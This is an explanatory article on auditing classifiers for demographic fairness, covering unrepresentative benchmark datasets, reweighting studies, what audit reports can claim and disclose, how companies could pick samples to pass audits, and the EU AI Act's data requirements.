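| Size | 32,000 images of 50,000 people | 1.6 million images, three-quarters of them generated | 237,000 recordings based on 50 speakers |
| Women and men | 21% and 67%, with the rest mostly unclear | Roughly equal | 25 of each |
| Age | 5% appear to be over 65 | Half are 25 to 44 | 20s to over 70 |
| Source of age and gender labels | Trained annotators, from appearance | Mostly software | Parliamentary dataset and public records |
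| Source of people | Photographs with matching captions or tags | Existing public datasets | European Parliament |

FACET is not balanced by gender or age. It has about 3,000 people who look older than 65, an average of fewer than 60 in each of its 52 categories. One program detected older backpackers much less reliably than younger ones (average recall 30% against 45%), but did better on older drummers than on younger ones (34% against 20%). With so few older people in each category, an auditor should be wary of any single result. The older people in FACET were photographed at work, playing music or doing sport, so a housebound 80-year-old had little chance of being included.

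AI-Face is roughly balanced by gender, but the lightest three of its ten skin tones make up less than 1% of the images. Lin and colleagues trained their software for labeling age and gender on pictures from the film site IMDb and from Wikipedia, so the age and gender labels depend on how well software trained largely on well-known people works on other faces.

*SCDF* is the clearest example of a balanced dataset made up of unusual people. It has five women and five men for each of five languages, which suits comparisons between the sexes within a language. The speakers are largely politicians, so an auditor could use it to learn whether a detector works equally well on women and men in politics, but not whether it works on a retired woman phoning her bank.

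The balanced dataset also gives less precision than its number of recordings suggests, because each speaker's voice appears in 4,720 synthetic recordings. Three of five detectors showed statistically significant differences between the sexes, but the tests used scores for individual recordings. With 25 people of each sex, the real uncertainty is larger. One detector's error rate (at the setting where it makes both kinds of mistake equally often) rose from 9% for speakers under 40 to 17% for those over 70. This is a reason to test more older speakers, though the figures come from a small group of politicians.

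A newer benchmark, FHIBE, recruited people more widely. According to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025), it contains over 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 participants from more than 80 countries or areas, all of whom consented and were paid. The dataset's paper, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, gives good legal and ethical reasons for not taking people's pictures from the web without consent. However, requiring consent means relying on volunteers, and FHIBE averages fewer than 25 participants per country or area.

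### Repairing the audit and repairing the model

Weighting an audit changes how the auditor counts a classifier's mistakes. It does not change the classifier, which still mislabels 185,000 people in the city. Developers can change the classifier by weighting or rebalancing its training data, but better training data do not make a student audit accurate.

Borza and colleagues recount that the Framingham Heart Study, which began in 1948, originally recruited almost only white people. Its formula for predicting heart disease was inaccurate for other populations. When researchers kept the same risk factors but recalculated their coefficients on racially diverse groups, the formula worked about equally well for each group.

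In their own experiments, Borza and colleagues found that "more representative datasets rarely yield fairer classifiers". On Adult Income, a dataset for predicting who earns at least $50,000, they varied each group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. The share had little effect on any group's results except at the extremes.

Results from intensive-care records were more mixed. When the researchers picked patients directly, increasing a group's share of the training data usually helped that group, or at least did no harm. But they could find a mix that equalised performance only for age. For gender and ethnicity, the classifier ranked one group's patients more accurately whatever the mix. When the researchers had to choose hospitals instead of patients, raising a group's share above its share of the test data made the results worse for every group,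 perhaps because the extra patients came from a few unusual hospitals.

Their explanation is that some groups are harder to learn about. For a simple classifier that applies a cut-off to a single number, they derive

expected difference in error = 0.80 × (σ₁/√n₁ − σ₂/√n₂)

where n is the number of training examples from each group and σ measures how unpredictable the right answers are in that group. The difference is zero when n₁/n₂ = (σ₁/σ₂)². If women's answers were twice as unpredictable as men's, the developer would need four women for every man. A training set that matched a half-female city would then favour men.

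In this formula, the difference also shrinks as both groups grow, so the formula is most informative about small training sets. The intensive-care experiment used sets of 2,000 records. For Adult Income, letting the classifier learn more complicated rules narrowed the gaps between groups. Overall accuracy also tended to improve, although the most complicated versions ranked people somewhat less well.

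Training on students alone is still not safe, because such a dataset has no non-students, and that is one of the extremes at which representation did matter. The experiments suggest that adding some older people to a dataset that has none may help a great deal, while small adjustments to their share after that may help little.

*Mind the Gaps* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for targeted collection. It predicted people's movements in one county and collected training data in batches, using group sizes and current accuracy to choose whom to add next. This reduced the disparity between groups by 30% to 50% in the early batches. By the fourth batch, every strategy had reached the same overall accuracy, so the advantage was mainly speed. The researchers also had to infer which group each person belonged to.

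### Correcting representation before adding fairness constraints

Developers often try to make a classifier fairer by adding a constraint, such as equal selection rates for women and men. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, argue that developers should first correct each group's share of the training data. Otherwise, a constraint may seem to improve accuracy only because it happens to give an under-represented group more influence.

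One experiment demonstrates this on income data in which women were 5% of the training examples and 50% of the target population. Adding a fairness constraint raised accuracy from 74.8% to 76.2%, but correcting the shares to match the population, without any constraint, raised it to 77.5%. Compared with that corrected model, the constraint lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. The argument is sound, but I would not rely on the exact figures, because in another experiment in the same paper an uncorrected model scored 82.3% on the same income data with the same number of training examples, even though women were 1% of them.

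Fully correcting the shares can be harmful when a group is tiny, for the same reason that a few heavily weighted people can ruin an audit. Asiaee and Aryan recommend weighting the group to a share somewhere between the two:

share used = (1 − γ) × target share + γ × training share

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1, which the developer can choose by testing several values on held-out data. It should be larger when the group is small or when the same model suits both groups.

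| Training examples (1% women) | No correction | Full correction | Partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 81.5% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| 500 | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| 1,000 | 82.3% | 81.8% | 82.4% |

Full correction was the least accurate in every row, and partial correction was hardly better than no correction. With 200 training examples, the classifier had only about two women to learn from. The method also assumes that the women in the training data are typical of women in the target population, so a developer with 20 mature students cannot use it to make a classifier suitable for everyone over 40.

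### When reweighting harms a small group

The word "reweighting" also refers to a different procedure, which Kamiran and Calders introduced to make training data "discrimination-free". It does not compare the data with a population. It gives each training example the weight

weight = (group's share × outcome's share) / share with both

so that group and outcome appear unrelated in the weighted data. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested this on 3,000 sets of simulated records for each of several conditions.

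In one condition, 20% of people belonged to a small group in which 13.5% had an illness, compared with 10% of everyone else. The overall illness rate was 10.7%. The procedure weighted each ill person by the overall rate divided by their group's rate, which gave 10.7 / 13.5, or 0.79, in the small group and 1.07 in the large group. Training with these weights made the classifier underestimate how common illness was in the small group.

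The classifier missed 36.8% of ill people in the small group, up from 30.7%, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members. In the large group, the share missed fell by about 2 points. The gap between the groups shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, so a fairness audit would have recorded an improvement, although three-quarters of the reduction came from missing more ill people in the small group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points.

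The harm appeared with all six types of classifier the researchers tried. With one, the groups had almost equal miss rates until reweighting created a gap of 4.3 points. Results were better when the small group had the lower illness rate. Its miss rate fell by 11.2 points, while the large group's rose by 2.

These simulations used correct diagnoses. If doctors had missed many cases in one group, its recorded illness rate would be too low, and reweighting might partly correct for that. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, 2025) compared ways of choosing training weights on 11 datasets and found that the benefit of the best method depended strongly on which fairness measure it was meant to improve. Ionescu and colleagues advise developers to check each group's error rates before and after reweighting, because the gap alone does not show whether one group's results improved or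 the other's got worse.

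## What an audit report may claim

A laboratory that can neither weight its sample nor recruit more widely can still publish an accurate report on the students it tested if it claims only what their results support. For example, the laboratory in the invented city found "no gender gap among 1,000 students". It tested 500 women and 500 men who answered its posters, and the classifier was right for 475 of each, or 95%.

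### From one result to several claims

| Claim | Status | What it needs besides the students' results |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier was right for 475 of the 500 women and 475 of the 500 men tested | Supported | A reliable test of who was drowsy |
| Among the university's students, accuracy differs by less than 3 points between women and men | Supported only with an assumption | The volunteers are typical of students of their sex |
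| Among the city's adults, accuracy differs by no more than about 8 points | Supported only with assumptions | The same, and accuracy for other adults is within 3 points of that for students of the same sex |
| The city has no gender gap | Not supported | Results from other adults |
| The classifier works equally well for women and men over 60 | Not supported | Results from people over 60 |
| The classifier misses drowsy women and drowsy men equally often | Not supported | The true positive rate for each sex |

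The second claim is worded "less than 3 points" because a sample of 1,000 people cannot show that the gap is exactly zero. If the volunteers are like a random draw of students, the 95% interval for the gap runs from 2.7 points in favour of men to 2.7 points in favour of women. Ceross and Zhu compare two versions of a model using a rule that also suits a single gap. The auditor chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and claims that the difference is within it only if the whole interval is. The laboratory can make its claim with a margin of 3 points, but the same data would be inconclusive with a margin of 2. Ceross and Zhu want auditors to fix the margin before they see the results, because a laboratory that had already calculated 2.7 could choose 3 to fit.

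The 8 points in the third claim are the 2.7 from random error plus 5.4 from the assumption about other adults. In the hidden-gap example the true difference was 9 points, so this claim would have been false. But unlike "The city has no gender gap", it states its assumptions, so a reader who knew that older people's glasses confuse the classifier could have seen which one to challenge.

The last claim fails because the laboratory compared only accuracy, which can hide a gap in the true positive rate, as it did in the audit of 2,000 students.

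### When students are the target population

If the university wants the classifier only for its own library at night, it needs only a claim about its students, and a random sample from the student register would support that claim. The mature students are no longer a problem either, because they are the people over 40 who will use the library.

Colleges already use classifiers on their students. An early warning system predicts which new students may not finish their programme, so that advisers can contact them. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) audited one such model on 168,550 first-semester records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. They trained the model on half the records, used a quarter to adjust its probability scores, and tested it on the remaining 42,138.

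| Group | Records in full data | Finishers correctly predicted to finish | Non-finishers wrongly predicted to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 116,775 | 93.8% | 43.0% |
| 25 to 35 | 32,416 | 97.9% | 62.1% |
| Over 35 | 16,259 | 96.6% | 66.8% |
| Age unknown | 3,100 | 93.7% | 37.1% |
| Women | 83,660 | 96.6% | 56.1% |
| Men | 84,736 | 93.1% | 40.6% |
| Gender unknown | 154 | 66.7% | 29.2% |

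The last column matters most to a struggling student, because advisers do not contact students the model predicts will finish. The model missed two-thirds of the over-35s who did not finish, compared with 43% of the under-25s. Random error cannot account for this 24-point gap, because the published rates imply that about 700 over-35s in the test set did not finish, which gives the gap a margin of error of about 4 points.

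The group whose gender is unknown combines non-binary students with those who declined to answer and those whose data are missing. Only 42 of them were in the test set. The group's 66.7% appears to be 12 students out of 18, with a 95% interval from about 41% to 87%. McConvey and colleagues advise caution with results for groups of fewer than 100.

This is far better evidence about students than a poster campaign could provide, since it covers nearly every new student with a known outcome instead of those who volunteered. It is still evidence about one college. Another university would have several reasons to doubt that the same percentages apply to it:

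- Its students may differ. International students made up 42% of the Ontario records, and the researchers built separate models for them and for domestic students because the two groups go through different admissions processes.
- It may define success differently. This college counts a student who transfers elsewhere as a failure, along with one who fails the course or runs out of money.
- It may have a different model. The researchers had no access to the commercial system that the college used, so they built a replica of the same general type. They cannot check whether the two make the same predictions.
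- The records run from 2008 to 2023. Canada capped student visas in 2024, so even this college's newest students may differ from those in the data.

The audit also has gaps that more records would not fill. The college knew for only 47% of students whether they were the first in their family to attend college, and the data do not include race or disability. McConvey and colleagues analysed age and gender separately, so they have no result for women over 35. They do not expect their exact error rates to hold elsewhere and offer them only to give a sense of scale.

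The results refute the claim that models of this type always work equally well for students of every age. To say how large the age gap is at a second university, someone would have to test the system there.

### What the report should disclose

Readers can check the claims against the evidence only if the report describes who took part and how the auditor calculated the results. Two recent proposals list what a report should include.

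*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* sets out nine items under three questions: what the audit compared, what that comparison is worth, and who is left worse off. The evidence comes from an experiment on US census data in which an automated audit chose between five versions of a classifier. Hiding some people's race and sex labels changed the choice in 37% of comparisons. Repeating the audit with every label present changed it in 54%, because each run used different random numbers and a different selection of records. The 37% alone is not enough to show that missing labels have a serious effect. For this reason, one of the nine items is how much a result changes when the auditor repeats the audit.

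Ceross and Zhu propose five items: the target, the audit data, the uncertainty, the decision margin and the results for each group. To test how much the method of calculating an interval matters, they simulated 2,000 audits of whether updating a model had changed a gap. Switching from one standard method to another raised the number of correct conclusions from 78 to 376, but also raised the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43, even though the data and the width of the intervals stayed the same. A report that gives only a "95% interval" omits the calculation method, which can determine the audit's conclusion.

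For both proposals, there is good evidence that leaving these items out can mislead readers, but none that including them helps. Nobody has yet tested either list on the regulators and buyers who would read the reports. The nine-item list assumes that the auditor has suitable test data, so it doesn't include the target population or how people were recruited. Those are the two most important facts about a student sample, and Ceross and Zhu's list includes both.

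New York City already requires some disclosure. According to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Local Law 144 requires published audits of automated hiring tools to compare selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The audits must also state where the data came from and how many people's categories are unknown. However, the city's rules let auditors exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. If a similar rule applied to age, the laboratory could leave out women over 40, who were 1% of its 2,000 volunteers, and its report would look more complete without them.

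For the 1,000 students, a full disclosure could fit on one page:

| Item | What the laboratory would write |
|---|---|
| Target population | The city's 1,000,000 adults |
| Recruitment | Posters on one campus, with payment; the 900,000 adults who are not students had no chance of taking part |
| Women tested | 18–24: 425; 25–39: 62; 40–59: 10; 60 and over: 0; age not given: 3 |
| Men tested | 18–24: 428; 25–39: 58; 40–59: 10; 60 and over: 0; age not given: 4 |
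| Source of age and gender | Participants' own answers on a form |
| Source of the right answers | A reaction-time test just before filming |
| Result | 95% accuracy for each sex; gap of 0 points, with a 95% interval of 2.7 points either way for students like these |
| Missing data | 1,060 students replied; 40 did not attend and 20 left before the end |
| No result for | Anyone over 60, and anyone who is not a student |

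Groups with zero people are easy to leave out, because most software prints only the groups it finds in the data. Without them, a reader may assume that "women" includes women of 70. If the report also gives true positive rates, it should include the number of drowsy people in each row, which would be about two for women aged 40 to 59. If software had estimated the ages from the videos, the report would also need to include the program's name and how often it is wrong.

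An audit report should give each group's results as well as the gap between groups. McConvey and colleagues tried six ways of adjusting the early warning model's predictions to make them fairer. One reduced the gender gap in the share of finishers correctly predicted to finish from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3 by predicting success for nearly everyone. As a result, the share of non-finishers the model missed rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men. The researchers call this "fairness theatre", in which the figure on the college's dashboard improves while more struggling students go without help.

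Ceross and Zhu found a milder case in their census example. The false positive rate for Black people still rose by 0.56 points under the equal weighting that showed a narrower gap between Black and White people.

### How a company can choose a sample that passes

A report can disclose all of this and still mislead if the organisation under audit picked the records. Suppose a company's hiring tool selects 20% of 5,000 women and 30% of 5,000 men. A common fairness measure, the disparate impact ratio, divides the lower selection rate by the higher. Here the ratio is 0.67, below a common pass mark of 0.8.

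Suppose a company has to give an auditor 1,000 records, half from each sex. A random draw would contain about 100 selected women and 150 selected men. The company instead hands over real records that include 114 selected women and 138 selected men. The ratio of selection rates is then 22.8% / 27.6%, or 0.83, and the tool passes. Random draws often miss the expected numbers by this much, so neither count looks suspicious. With 4,000 records, the same percentages would give 456 selected women where about 400 were expected, and a statistical test would almost certainly flag the difference.

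Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, studied how far a dishonest company could manipulate audit data to appear fair. They trained classifiers on seven datasets, all with ratios below 0.8, and used several methods to look for the smallest changes to the data that would raise each ratio. Some methods changed only which records were likely to be picked, and others altered the records. The researchers then drew many samples from the changed data and compared them with the full dataset using seven statistical tests.

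Samples a tenth the size of the original data could reach the pass mark on three of the seven datasets without failing any test. Two of these datasets started fairly close to it, at 0.67 and 0.69. The third, on bank fraud, started at 0.35, but only about 1% of its cases were positive, so changing a few of them was enough. On the other four datasets, no undetected sample had a ratio above 0.54. Doubling the sample size generally lowered the highest ratio that escaped detection, although samples from the same three datasets could still reach about 0.8.

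These results assume that the company knows which tests the authority will run, and Lafargue and colleagues think this is realistic. They advise auditors not to let the audited party choose the sample freely, and to keep the right to see the full dataset or request more records. They also recommend combining several tests, because a sample designed to pass one may fail another. Requiring a large sample is the most effective safeguard they found, though carefully chosen samples can still escape detection.

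A larger sample helps here because the authority has the full dataset to compare it with. But the tests cannot show whether that dataset resembles the people the company will use its classifier on. Suppose the maker of the drowsiness classifier holds videos of 10,000 students and gives the auditor a random 1,000. The sample would normally pass all seven tests, yet the accuracy measured on it would still be 13.5 points higher than the accuracy in the city. An auditor therefore needs to ask both who drew the sample from the dataset and how people got into the dataset.

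### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require developers of some systems to consider the second question. Its strictest general rules apply to "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the areas covered. Other high-risk systems are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices.

The current text of Article 10 of the Act, on the European Commission's *Article 10* (2026) page, requires the training, validation and testing data for these systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" in view of their intended purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. They must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, as far as the intended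 purpose requires.

Developers' data practices must cover how they collected the data, where it came from, what they assume it represents, and any gaps that would prevent them from complying. If a system does not involve training a model, these rules apply only to its test data. A careful audit report would disclose much of the same information.

Article 10 doesn't define how representative the data must be. It sets no minimum number of people for each group and does not require random sampling. A developer may also meet the standard with several datasets combined, so student data could be included if other data covered everyone else. If the city's drowsiness classifier counted as high-risk, a developer who had tested it only on students would struggle to argue that the data suited a population that is 90% non-students. Student records are the right kind of data for an early warning system,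 but because Article 10 refers to geographical setting, a university in Spain still has reason to ask whether records from Ontario are enough.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that developers would follow were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 10 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those used in education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products.

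Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The same amendment makes it easier to check which groups a sample includes. Article 10 used to let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, when they strictly needed it to detect and correct bias. The amendment moved this permission to a new Article 4a, extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, and kept the existing safeguards. An auditor who can lawfully record who has a disability, for instance, can at least count the disabled people in the sample.
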